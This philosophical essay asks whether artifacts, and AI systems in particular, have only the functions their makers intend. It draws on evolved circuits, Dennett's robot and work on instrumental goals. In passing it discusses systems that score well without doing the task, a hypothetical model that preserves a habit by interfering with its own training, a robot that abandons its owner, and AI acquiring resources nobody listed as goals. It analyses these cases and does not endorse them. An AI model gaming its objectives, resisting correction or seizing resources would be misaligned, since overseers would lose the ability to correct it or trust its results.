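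The same question arises about software that companies now sell for detecting lies from people's faces. If the software can't do this, its customers still have a plan for using it and a salesman's assurance that it works. On the strict reading, that assurance alone doesn't justify them in saying that its function is to detect lies.

### How people sort artifacts

Houkes and Vermaas say that armchair metaphysics can't settle how to classify artifacts, because the answer depends partly on how communities standardize the artifacts' use. Psychologists have studied the related question of how individuals decide what to call an object.

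Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson tested the idea that function is the core of concepts such as "sweater" and "boat". *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989) reported two experiments, three years before their best-known paper. They first asked several groups of people for the functions and typical features of common objects, and kept the 12 categories on which people agreed. Other participants then read descriptions of objects and rated whether each belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") through 4 ("can't decide") to 7 ("definitely is").

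The first experiment, with 40 participants, tested whether having the right function is enough for an object to belong to a category. One description was of a woolen thing with buttons and sleeves, worn over a shirt for extra warmth. Another was of a rubber thing with the same function, but with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Across all the categories, normal objects had a mean rating of 6.58 and unusual ones 4.35. Seven of the 12 unusual objects scored above the midpoint and five below it.

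The second experiment, with 56 participants, kept the boats' normal appearance and varied their function. All were wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides.

| What the "boat" was made to do | Type of change | Mean rating, all categories | Categories above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry people over water for work or recreation | None | 6.54 | not given |
| Hold dangerous criminals or exiles offshore | Related function | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
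| Shelter and transport marine animals returning to their habitat | Bizarre function | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Collect marine samples, with no people ever on board | Normal function ruled out | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Malt and Johnson conclude that the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary for membership. Their case against necessity is the weaker one. The mean of 4.14 in the last row is very close to "can't decide", so it is poor evidence that people accepted these objects. One could also argue that a vessel for collecting samples still does what boats do, if boats are for carrying things over water. Malt and Johnson reply that such a broad function would also fit rafts and life preservers, so we could not use it to identify boats.

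The experiments were not designed to set use against intention. The sweater is described by what people use it for, and the boats by what someone made them to do. In the 1992 study the wording was closer to intention. Decock (2009) reports in *Artefacts and Categories* that most participants denied that a rubber sphere hitched to a team of dolphins was a boat, even though it was "manufactured and sold" to carry people over water. They accepted as a boat a wedge-shaped object with a sail that someone had manufactured as an offshore prison.

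In 1996 Paul Bloom tried to save the role of the maker's intention by changing what the maker must intend. On his theory, members of an artifact kind are things that people "successfully created with the intention that they belong to the same kind" as earlier members. A boat's maker must have meant to make a boat, which is different from meaning to make something that carries people over water. We can't see the intention, so we infer it from appearance and use. Someone who made a thing with a sail and an anchor almost certainly meant to make a boat, while hardly anyone with that intention would make a rubber sphere with dolphins. Bloom can therefore accept Malt and Johnson's results, and much of his case consists of reinterpreting them.

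Other experiments support him more directly. Participants read a story in which an object's maker intends one function and its current user gives it another, and then say what the object is or what it is for. According to German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007), adults in such studies tend to go by the maker's intention, just as most of us think a fountain pen is still a pen while somebody stirs coffee with it. Kelemen and Carey (2007) explain this by a "design stance": adults think of an artifact as something designed to serve a function, and they use that function to explain its other features.

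But the user in such a story has only just found a new use for the object. An experiment about one person and a pen is weak evidence about pipe cleaners, where a whole market has moved to the new use. Results with children are also mixed. Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008), in *Was It Designed To Do That?*, found that preschoolers who asked about an unfamiliar object kept asking when they heard an implausible function, which suggests that they care what it was designed for. Truxaw et al. (2006) question whether such studies show that young children track the creator's intentions, since the children may be responding to any purpose the object could sensibly serve.

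Malt and Johnson objected in 1998 that Bloom had not made clear why people would need to know the creator's intention to classify an object, or how they would find it out. Steven Sloman and Malt later added two objections, which Decock summarizes. The first is that the theory is circular, because the first maker of a chair could hardly intend it to belong to a kind that did not yet exist. Thomasson's requirement of a substantive concept is meant to meet this objection. The second, an empirical objection, is that telling people what the creator intended doesn't always make their classifications clearer. In further experiments, Malt and Sloman found that classification varied with what people were trying to communicate, and that the creator's intention mattered for some purposes and not others.

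Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) found that people use different information to judge what an object is for and to decide what category it belongs to. This counts against inferring directly from "it is for serving users" that "it is a tool". None of these experiments can show what artifacts really are, but they help explain why the inference feels natural. Gelman (2013), in *Artifacts and essentialism*, describes essentialism as an intuitive belief that things have a hidden inner nature, and argues that people extend it to individual artifacts because of their history. Someone who thinks this way will expect the builders' purpose to remain part of an AI system's nature, whatever later happens to it.

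### One model in two deployments

Suppose a company trains a language model and uses the same weights in two products. In the first, a lawyer types a question, and the model finds relevant cases and summarizes them for her to check. In the second, a program gives the model a goal, such as preparing a contract, and carries out each step the model proposes, like opening a file or sending an email. The program returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the model signals that the task is finished.

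*The Death of the Legal Author* describes lawyers already using language models both as an aid in daily tasks and as semi-autonomous drafters. In 2023 a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and got back a complete draft law with justifications. The paper reports that the council adopted it before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The model did much more than look things up, though the process was not autonomous, since a person submitted the draft and the council voted on it.

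On Cummins's account, the model has a different function in each product. In the first it contributes to the lawyer's research, and in the second it chooses the steps by which a larger system produces a contract. Preston would also ask why companies keep making such models. If they train each new one partly because its predecessors sold well as search aids and partly because they worked in loops, models of this type have two proper functions, as aspirin does.

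On the ICE theory, the two products have different use plans. The lawyer's plan for the first is to ask, read and check. Her plan for the second is to state a goal, grant access to files and email, and review the result. In the second plan she relies on the model's capacity to choose actions that lead to her goal, so choosing such actions can be the model's function, even if the engineers who trained it thought of it only as a search aid. The company that built the loop is a designer in Houkes and Vermaas's sense, even if it never changed the model's weights.

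Someone who runs a model in a loop must also be able to justify believing that it has the capacity this use requires. A good record in answering questions is weak support for that belief. A search aid that misreads a request produces a bad summary, but a model in a loop can act on its misreading many times before anyone looks. Someone who says the model is safe in the loop because it has always been a tool is using evidence from one plan for using the model to support a different plan.

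But both products may have the same chat window. If people classify things largely by appearance, as the boat experiments suggest, users may keep calling the model a search tool after the company connects it to their email.

A use plan can give a role to something with goals of its own, so it doesn't follow that the model is a tool in the first product and an agent in the second. Houkes and Vermaas remark that we may be said to use taxi drivers to get from the airport to a hotel. They don't count taxi drivers as artifacts, because they require that somebody intentionally produced an artifact for a purpose. A company did produce the model for a purpose, so the model is an artifact in both products, and it has a function in each use plan. But the lawyer can't tell from either fact whether it will pursue only the goal she typed.

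## An evolved circuit: function from selection without a design

People chose the teeth of the zipper, the shape of the plate and the dose in the aspirin tablet, but nobody chose the layout of an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced in the 1990s. He used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tests many random variants of something and builds the next batch from altered copies of the better ones. The circuit therefore had a long history of selection before anybody could have used it, whereas the first zipper had none.

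### Thompson's experiment

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) started with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can change by sending it a new string of bits. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbors. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell in that corner did and where it got and sent its signals.

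He wanted the chip to tell apart two tones, of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, so many people thought the task was impossible.

1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
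2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each frequency, in random order. The score depended on how far the average output voltage for one tone differed from the average for the other.
3. It copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It bred the other 49 from parents that it picked by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one.
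4. Most offspring combined parts of two parents, and each had on average 2.7 random changes to its bits.
5. The computer then tested the new generation in the same way.

No string in the first generation could do the task. The best one output a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and at around generation 4,100 the last occasional spikes disappeared. Thompson let the program run to generation 5,000 and took the best circuit from that generation as the final one. The run took two to three weeks, while he worked on another project.

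Engineers design the cells of such a chip as logic gates, whose voltage should be either fully high or fully low. Partway through the run, the evolved circuit was instead using the gates as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, which produced waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the circuit's connections and found that about half of the cells and wires had no path to the output. A program then held each cell's output constant in turn, releasing the cell if performance dropped and otherwise leaving it fixed. Thompson could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without harming the circuit, even though some of them had no path to the output. One sent its result nowhere, yet holding it constant severely degraded performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbors through the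 power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis indicated that they fine-tuned delays in nearby signals, although the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained.

### Receivers and dead chips

The circuit suited the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10-degree Celsius range that the laboratory had gone through during the run, but it made errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the winning string onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

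Paul Layzell got a stranger result from the same approach. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly alternating signal, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The circuit had to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without capacitors. Transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Ten of his 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

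Some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in.

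This line of research stalled when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and its successors came with secret configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it on a newer chip whose format other people had worked out. They evolved a pulse oscillator and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third gave a completely different frequency. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported replicating the tone circuit on modern hardware. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) argues for using a trained neural network instead, partly because an evolutionary search must be run in full again for every new circuit.

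### The etiological theory

Larry Wright gave the etiological theory its classic statement in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is to do Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood gets pumped because hearts are there. Eaton repeats Wright's example of something that fails the first condition. A nut comes loose in an engine and happens to fall under the screw that adjusts a valve, so that a badly adjusted valve now works properly. On Cummins's account of system functions, adjusting the valve could count as the nut's function. But the nut isn't there because it adjusts the valve, so on Wright's analysis that is not its function.

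Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the case of a gas leak. A scientist builds a laser with a rubber hose that carries chlorine gas. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it, so it meets the first condition. The gas escapes because of the break, so it also meets the second. Wright's analysis therefore implies that the break has the function of releasing gas, even though we wouldn't ordinarily call it a working part of the hose.

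The example does not count against Millikan's theory, because the theory requires reproduction. An item has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items and exists partly because those items had a certain effect. The break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks, so it has no such function. An animal's heart does have one, since it descends from earlier hearts and exists partly because they pumped blood. The theory also allows for malfunction, because the function comes from the ancestors, so a heart too damaged to pump is still supposed to pump.

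Neander, who explains birds' wings in much the same way, calls this kind of function a selected effect. Hearts also make a thumping noise, as our ancestors' hearts did, but the noise didn't help those ancestors survive, so making it is not a function of the heart.

A selected effect can change while the object stays the same. Eaton's example is the Basset hound, whose long ears trap scent near the ground. Breeders once favored long ears for this reason, but hardly anyone in the United States has hunted with Bassets for a long time, and breeders now keep the ears long because people find them cute. If recent selection determines function, the ears' function is now to look cute.

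Another well-known objection concerns accidental duplicates. Suppose one of Thompson's 50 random strings had by luck been identical to the final one. This is possible, though the odds against it for any one string are about 2^1,800 to 1. Its cells would have worked exactly as the final circuit's cells did, yet on the etiological theory none of them would have had a function, because nothing had yet selected them. That sounds wrong to many people. A defender can reply that the gap would have lasted only one generation, since the program always copied the best string, but the objection is harder to answer for a duplicate that nothing ever copies.

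### A role that nobody had in mind

The intentional theorist can easily explain the function of the circuit as a whole. It is for telling two tones apart because Thompson chose that task for it. The use-based theorist has less to go on, since Thompson meant the task as a first step toward pattern recognition, not as an application. He mentions that such a circuit could decode data sent over a telephone line, but nobody had a plan for using this one.

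The cells are different, because no one had any intention about what a particular cell should do. On the etiological theory a cell can get a function in these steps:

1. A random change to the string alters what a cell does, for example by slightly delaying a signal next to it.
2. The altered circuit separates the tones better and scores higher.
3. The string leaves more copies, so the new setting spreads.
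4. The cell in later circuits is there, set as it is, because its predecessors delayed that signal. Delaying the signal is its function.

Nobody has to notice any of this. Thompson could have thrown his oscilloscope away and the cell would still have had the function.

An intentional theorist might fairly reply that Thompson intended every cell to do whatever helps to separate the tones. But that intention gives each cell only a very general function, and Thompson could have it without knowing what any particular cell did. The chip's manufacturer also had an intention for every cell, which was that it perform logic. Neither intention explains why an engineer can't switch off a cell whose output goes nowhere without impairing the circuit.

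The theory doesn't give every surviving cell a function. Thompson could fix the outputs of 68 of the 100 cells without affecting the circuit's behavior. Copying preserved their settings along with the rest of the string, but that isn't evidence that selection favored them for anything. Similarly, a useless gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one.

Selection also need not have favored every cell that makes a difference. Thompson's method of fixing cells shows what each one contributes now, which is its system function. Some cells in the top left corner contributed so little that his program missed the effect of fixing any one of them, even though its tests were longer than those in the evolutionary run. He noticed the effect only when he fixed them all and watched the screen for minutes at a time. Each circuit was tested for five seconds during evolution, so such small differences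 may never have affected selection. If so, those cells help the circuit but are not there because they help, like Wright's nut in the engine. The unconnected cell whose loss severely degraded the circuit is a much better candidate for a selected function. Confirming either case would require testing what the settings in earlier generations did.

### When the maker's wish and the score differ

Thompson chose the task, but a formula selected the circuits by measuring a difference between average voltages. The formula was close to what he wanted, partly because he had corrected it. In an uncorrected version, circuits that just passed the input straight to the output earned a small score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly to frequency, and the population got stuck there. He added two constants to give such circuits a score of zero. In an earlier attempt he had scored only whether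 the output was above or below a threshold, and nothing useful evolved. The formula also gave the same score whichever tone produced the high voltage, and late in the run the best circuit swapped the two tones' outputs. Thompson didn't mind, so the formula matched his intention in this respect.

Layzell wanted oscillators, so on an intentional theory his receivers are for oscillating. They fail at this, as Whitcomb Judson's first fastener failed to fasten. On Thomasson's condition they are not oscillators at all, because the intention to make one did not succeed.

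On the etiological theory, the receivers succeeded because they amplified a signal that happened to be in the air, and their ancestors had been copied for doing the same. A receiver that lost its aerial would be defective, even though the loss would not have harmed Layzell.

Neander's theory can support either verdict, because it allows functions to come from intentional as well as natural selection. Layzell built the scoring rule and deliberately rewarded strong output, so if the program counts as his instrument, he selected these circuits himself for their strength. But he rewarded strength only as a stage on the way to oscillation, and he had no idea that radio signals would provide it. On balance, the better reading is that he intended the rule but not the circuits it favored.

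Eaton thinks makers are often reliable guides to function because they usually do the selecting, so they know which performance led to further copies. But Layzell had set up the selecting and didn't know which performance that was until he connected an oscilloscope.

The etiological theorist also has a problem, because it is unclear exactly what selection favored. It could be picking up radio waves, producing a strong output near 25 kilohertz for two milliseconds, or getting a high score, since these went together in that laboratory. Philosophers know the same problem from frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing and mostly catch flies. Millikan thinks that the frog's visual system is for detecting food, while Neander thinks that it is for detecting small, dark, moving things. The aerial may have all three functions, since it picks up radio waves, which strengthens the output, which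 raises the score. Oscillating is not one of its functions under any of these descriptions.

Use-based theories don't help much in determining the receivers' function. Nobody had a plan for using them as radios, and once Layzell had seen the oscilloscope output, he could no longer justify a plan for using them as oscillators.

The history of selection is a better guide to how the circuit will behave than Layzell's intention. Someone who knows what earned the score would expect the 25 kilohertz signal to disappear in a room without computers, which they would have no reason to expect if they knew only what Layzell wanted.

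### Grapes and rye

Breeding combines human purposes with biological reproduction, and the two usually support each other. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, uses the example of seedless grapes. He argues that the fruit keeps its biological function, even though it seems to have only the cultural one of pleasing people. It still attracts animals, in this case humans, who eat it and spread the plant by taking cuttings instead of scattering seeds. The cultural function therefore serves the biological one, and vice versa. Thompson's circuit was in a similar position, because a string got copied by producing the behavior he wanted.

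Selection by people does not always work in their favor. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that rye began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the weeds they recognized and sieved out seeds that were the wrong size, so the rye that most resembled wheat survived. On the etiological theory, the resemblance had the function of getting rye past the farmers, even though the farmers did the selecting and wanted to keep rye out. Layzell's receivers are more like the rye than the grapes, because the selection that produced them also favored something the selector did not want.

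### Training and selection

Training a neural network resembles this process in one important respect. Its weights have the values they have because of their effects on a score, and nobody needs to know what any particular weight does. The method is different, however. For each weight, the algorithm calculates the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed the same. Then it applies a simple rule:

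new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The final value of a weight is therefore its random starting value plus a long series of small adjustments. The algorithm made each adjustment because it should reduce the error on the examples at hand. Under this rule, a weight that never affects the error has a slope of zero and never changes. Like the idle cells in Thompson's circuit, it is part of the finished system but has no function.

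The rule differs from evolution in three ways. It adjusts a single network, so there is no population of rivals. The network doesn't reproduce, so its weights are not copies of earlier weights that did well. And the changes are not random, because the rule uses the slope to choose their direction in advance, whereas Thompson's program altered bits blindly and found out afterward whether this had helped.

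The lack of randomness should worry an etiological theorist least. Eaton points out that breeders often plan the variation they select from, and she thinks this makes selection faster but doesn't change the kind of process it is. Training also tests a change to a weight after making it. If the change turns out badly on later examples, later adjustments push the weight back, so a value that lasts has been through many such tests. This is one reply to the objection that the algorithm adjusts a weight for what the change is expected to do, while etiological functions depend on what something has already done.

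The lack of copying is a more serious problem. On Millikan's theory, a weight can't have a direct proper function without ancestors, though it might derive one from the training process that produced it. Wright's original analysis doesn't require ancestors, but it also assigns a function to the gas leak. Justin Garson proposes a position in between, on which a thing can also get a function by lasting longer than its rivals because of what it does. His example is connections between nerve cells, some of which the brain keeps while eliminating others. But he still requires a population of rivals, and it isn't obvious that the weights of a network are rivals of one another. Nicholas Shea and Patrick Butlin accept learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

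An older machine suggests that copying may not be essential. Bird and Layzell describe a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, a dish of ferrous sulfate solution with platinum electrodes. Iron threads grew where current flowed and dissolved where it didn't. When the device responded as the user wanted, the user rewarded it with more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, Pask trained such a device to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one, nearly the same task as Thompson's. He used a single dish, with no generations of copies. It would be odd to say that parts of Thompson's circuit were for telling tones apart but that no thread in Pask's dish was. Garson could accept this case more easily than that of a neural network, though, because the threads competed for a limited current.

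The theory came to require reproduction partly to exclude cases like the gas leak, but there may be another way to exclude them. The leak lasted because it knocked out the only person who would have fixed it, whereas a weight keeps its value after the training algorithm has had many chances to change it. If that difference is what matters, the theory can allow functions in trained networks and still exclude the leak. A model that preserved a habit by interfering with its own training would then not give the habit a function, because the habit would have lasted by preventing correction rather than surviving it.

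Copying does occur at the level of whole models. Companies train several versions of a model, discard the poor ones and start new models from the weights or methods of the successful ones. The classic theory applies at that level with little change, but it explains why a type of model exists, not why a particular weight has its value.

Training by gradient can also produce parts that nobody had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to an earlier collection about evolutionary algorithms, describes 26 cases in which learning systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them. One is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It placed a stone on the fifth line, although players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Its builders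 wanted it to win, and training had favored this way of playing because it helped, much as Thompson wanted a tone detector and got one that relied on unconnected cells. In other cases, closer to Layzell's receivers, systems scored well without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. But it does show that a system can score well in ways its builders never intended, even without a population or copying.

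## Dennett's coin machine and robot: purposes their makers did not give them

Layzell's receivers picked up radio signals he never meant them to use, but nobody would say the receivers had purposes of their own. Many philosophers think no artifact could have any, however clever. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett (1988) challenged this view with two thought experiments, one about a vending machine and the other about a robot.

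Dennett's opponents distinguish two kinds of "intentionality", the philosophers' word for being about something. A map is about a city only because people make and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thought about the city seems to be about it without anyone's help, so philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor call its intentionality original. They apply the same distinction to goals. On this view, if somebody turned an encyclopedia into a program that answers questions, the program would be "still just a tool", because its only goal, answering correctly, would come from us. Dennett uses these words to state the view he is attacking, which he calls persuasive but not really an argument.

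### The coin machine in Panama

A soft-drink machine in the United States has a device designed to accept quarters and reject other objects. When it accepts a quarter, it goes into a certain physical state. A worthless metal disk sometimes puts it into the same state, and we say that it has made a mistake. But nothing in the mechanism makes this a mistake, because a device for detecting either quarters or such disks could have the same mechanism, and its response would be correct. Accepting the disk counts as an error only because the designers, owners and users want the machine to take quarters.

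Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. According to a coin dealer Dennett consulted, standard vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The machine behaves exactly as before, but a US quarter is now the wrong coin.

Dennett, following Millikan, says that whether the machine correctly detects its first quarter-balboa or mistakes it for a US quarter depends on how the machine came to be there. If the local soft-drink franchise holder chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the first coin onward. If it arrived by mistake, accepting the first coin doesn't count as detecting a quarter-balboa, and the machine gets its new function when somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

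All three families of theory are compatible with this. The franchise holder has a new use plan for the machine. He has also selected it for an effect, which is enough to give it a function on Neander's theory. On Millikan's theory, the machine could derive its new function from his intention.

The case counts against the second step of the argument that AI systems are tools because engineers built them as tools. The machine's makers meant it to detect US quarters, but their intention no longer determines what it is for in Panama. Its new function also comes from people, though, so anyone who called it a tool before can still call it one. Fodor thought the example irrelevant for a similar reason, since he already agreed that artifacts borrow their purposes from us. Dennett wants to show that our own purposes are borrowed too, and for that he needs a more complicated artifact.

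### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett imagines that you want to experience life in the 25th century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on your distant descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to put a freeway there. So you build a giant robot and install the capsule inside it. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

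You will be unconscious and unable to steer the robot, so it has to find energy and avoid danger on its own. If other people have the same idea, it must also compete with their robots, and with your own descendants, for scarce supplies, and judge when an alliance is worth making. So you design it to work out subsidiary goals from its circumstances and its ultimate goal of preserving you. Some of these may become century-long projects, and some of the projects will be unwise. Another robot might even persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

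On the view that Dennett opposes, the robot only seems to plan and decide, and any purposes it has are borrowed from you. He doesn't try to refute this directly. He argues instead that it has a consequence his opponents won't like:

1. The robot's purposes are borrowed because it exists only to preserve its owner, and its other goals derive from that one.
2. Richard Dawkins describes people and other organisms as "survival machines", which exist because they preserved the genes inside them.
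3. So we stand to our genes as the robot stands to its owner.
4. So if the robot's purposes are borrowed, ours are too.

Our goals can conflict with the interests of our genes, as when a couple decides not to have children. This doesn't show that our goals are originally our own, because the robot's goals can also conflict with its owner's interests. Dennett accepts that our purposes are derived but thinks they are just as real. If any purposes are original, he thinks, they are those of natural selection, which has no mind or foresight.

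The third step is the weakest, because the owner planned the robot and genes do not plan. Dennett answers that natural selection can favor a thing for one reason rather than another even though no one has that reason in mind. This answer relies on the etiological theory, so someone who rejects that theory can reject the parallel between the owner and the genes.

Someone who accepts Dennett's argument can still object that a tool serves its user's goals, and genes, strictly speaking, have no goals for us to serve. So the robot might be a tool and we might not be, even though its purposes and ours both came from elsewhere. But taxi drivers also serve a user's goals, and they aren't tools, so having a user isn't enough to make the robot a tool. It must also have no goals of its own.

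Calling a goal the robot's "own" can be a claim about where the goal came from or about how the robot now pursues it. If the claim is about origin, then on Dennett's argument people have no goals of their own either, and the taxi driver is a tool after all. If it is about pursuit, we have to look at the robot's behavior. Suppose the robot collects fuel for the winter. If it stops when it has enough, collecting fuel is only a means of preserving its owner. If it keeps collecting while the capsule overheats, it is no longer serving the owner. That alone doesn't show that it has a goal, because a stuck valve can also keep filling a tank. But the comparison with a valve is hard to maintain if the robot also finds ways around every obstacle to getting more fuel.

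Dennett thinks that when two accounts of what a thing is for fit equally well, there is no hidden fact that makes one of them the true one. He imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Even if we are certain what the maker intended, we learn little from that about the object's future. Dennett thinks we judge function more reliably by looking at what a thing does well than by listening to what people say about it. This counts against taking the builders' word that a system is a tool, and also against insisting that it is really an agent underneath.

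Fred Dretske took a position between Dennett's and Searle's. He thought that the functions engineers give a machine are merely assigned, but that the machine's internal states could acquire functions of their own as it learned from its environment. He told Dennett that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it from the start. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the learning period and what follows, and that any such line would be arbitrary. Dennett agreed with Fodor, and added that if learning could give a machine's states functions of their own, natural selection could do the same for states that an organism inherits. These are good objections to the claim that learning fixes exactly what a state means, but weaker objections to the claim that learning can give a machine functions its engineers never assigned,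 which is the part of Dretske's view that matters for trained models.

### The tie to the makers

Deborah Johnson thinks philosophers go wrong as soon as they consider the machine apart from the people who make and use it. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) uses the standard account of action, on which an agent's internal states must cause an outward event that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She allows that a computer can meet these conditions. But the internal states must also include an intending to act, which comes from the agent's freedom, and she argues that computers have no such state. Their designers have only made them ready to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs.

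Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then describes a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns which techniques work best. In time its designer may not know exactly how it does this. In her view, the program still depends on its designer and user just as the landmine does. "Even when it learns," she writes, "it learns as it was programmed to learn."

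That is true of how the program learns, but it need not be true of what it learns. Suppose the program learns that hospitals are the easiest targets because they rarely update their computers. The designer chose the rule for keeping techniques that work, but the hospitals' neglect determined which techniques worked. Similarly, Thompson wrote the program that produced his circuit but did not design the unconnected cell that the circuit needed.

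Johnson also concludes more than her argument supports. Some people say that learning systems are free because their behavior is not fully determined. She replies that we can't know whether their unpredictability is like human freedom. That is a reason to leave the question open, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. She still considers them "moral entities" rather than neutral tools, because what their designers have prepared them to do makes a moral difference.

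Two years later, Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, extended this criticism to Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. Floridi and Sanders had proposed that a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can operate without outside influence, and learns from its interactions. They applied this test at a chosen "level of abstraction", considering some features of a system and ignoring others. At a high enough level, a person and a program can both pass. Johnson and Miller replied that computer systems are "always tethered (connected) to human beings" (quoted in Popa, *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

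Floridi and Sanders leave the designers out of their description of a system, and Johnson and Miller insist on including them, so each side can complain that the other's description decides the matter in advance. But both sides can accept that a system is tied to its designers. The issue is how much that tie limits what the system does, and calling the system "tethered" doesn't settle this. Dennett's robot is closely tied to the human being it carries inside it, but that passenger has no say in where it goes.

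Popa sides with Johnson and Miller on responsibility but accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense. Popa adopts a definition on which a minimal agent is distinguishable from its environment and does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. For AI, that goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system. Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognize warning signs that nobody listed, and set itself sub-goals, but the aim of improving the user's health comes from its designers. Popa says the same about artificial organisms that might one day reproduce. Their offspring would exist because of the goals of a research project, for which reproduction might be cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

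Dennett's parallel is a problem for Popa, who contrasts these systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction come from biology. Animals didn't choose their goals either, so if a system's goals belong to its designer because they came from the designer, we need to know why goals that came from natural selection belong to the animal. Popa could answer that a designer can have goals and natural selection can't. That is a good reason to hold designers accountable for the goals they set, but it doesn't show that a system can't have goals too.

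Popa's notion of a sub-goal also doesn't cover every case. A sub-goal is supposed to help achieve the main goal, so the notion fits a robot that looks for fuel to keep its owner alive, but not one that has abandoned its owner for another robot's cause. Popa can rightly say that the second robot has failed to do what it is for, but knowing what its designer wanted would be little help in predicting what it will do next.

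Joanna Bryson draws a stricter conclusion from the fact that people make these machines. She regards robots as property that people design and own. According to Popa, Bryson and Kime's *Just an Artifact* (2011) treats AI systems simply as tools or other artifacts and holds the developer responsible for them. Bryson asks what sort of machine we should build as well as what moral status a machine deserves, since we decide what to build.

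But people own dogs too, so ownership doesn't show that something is a tool. Bryson's view is stronger as advice to builders, who perhaps should make only machines that nobody could mistake for more than property. Like Suleyman's similar demand, however, this advice assumes that builders will get the kind of machine they set out to make.

### Ends that need unlisted means

Builders may not get what they intended even when a system does what they asked. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* explains why with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, or what must be true for a certain end to be achieved. Wood has no natural tendency to be slept on, but a carpenter who wants to make a bed must shape it into something stable, roughly level and of a suitable size. These requirements come from the carpenter's end, not from the nature of wood.

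People impose an end on an AI system through training and deployment. The paper argues that if training rewards long-term planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for that end even if no designer listed it as a goal. Dennett's robot, for example, needs fuel to protect the capsule, so nobody has to tell it to want fuel.

The paper also allows for goal-like behavior that arises by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for some other purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request may combine with one of a system's capabilities in a way nobody foresaw. The paper concludes that we should manage such tendencies, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans, instead of trying to remove them like software bugs.

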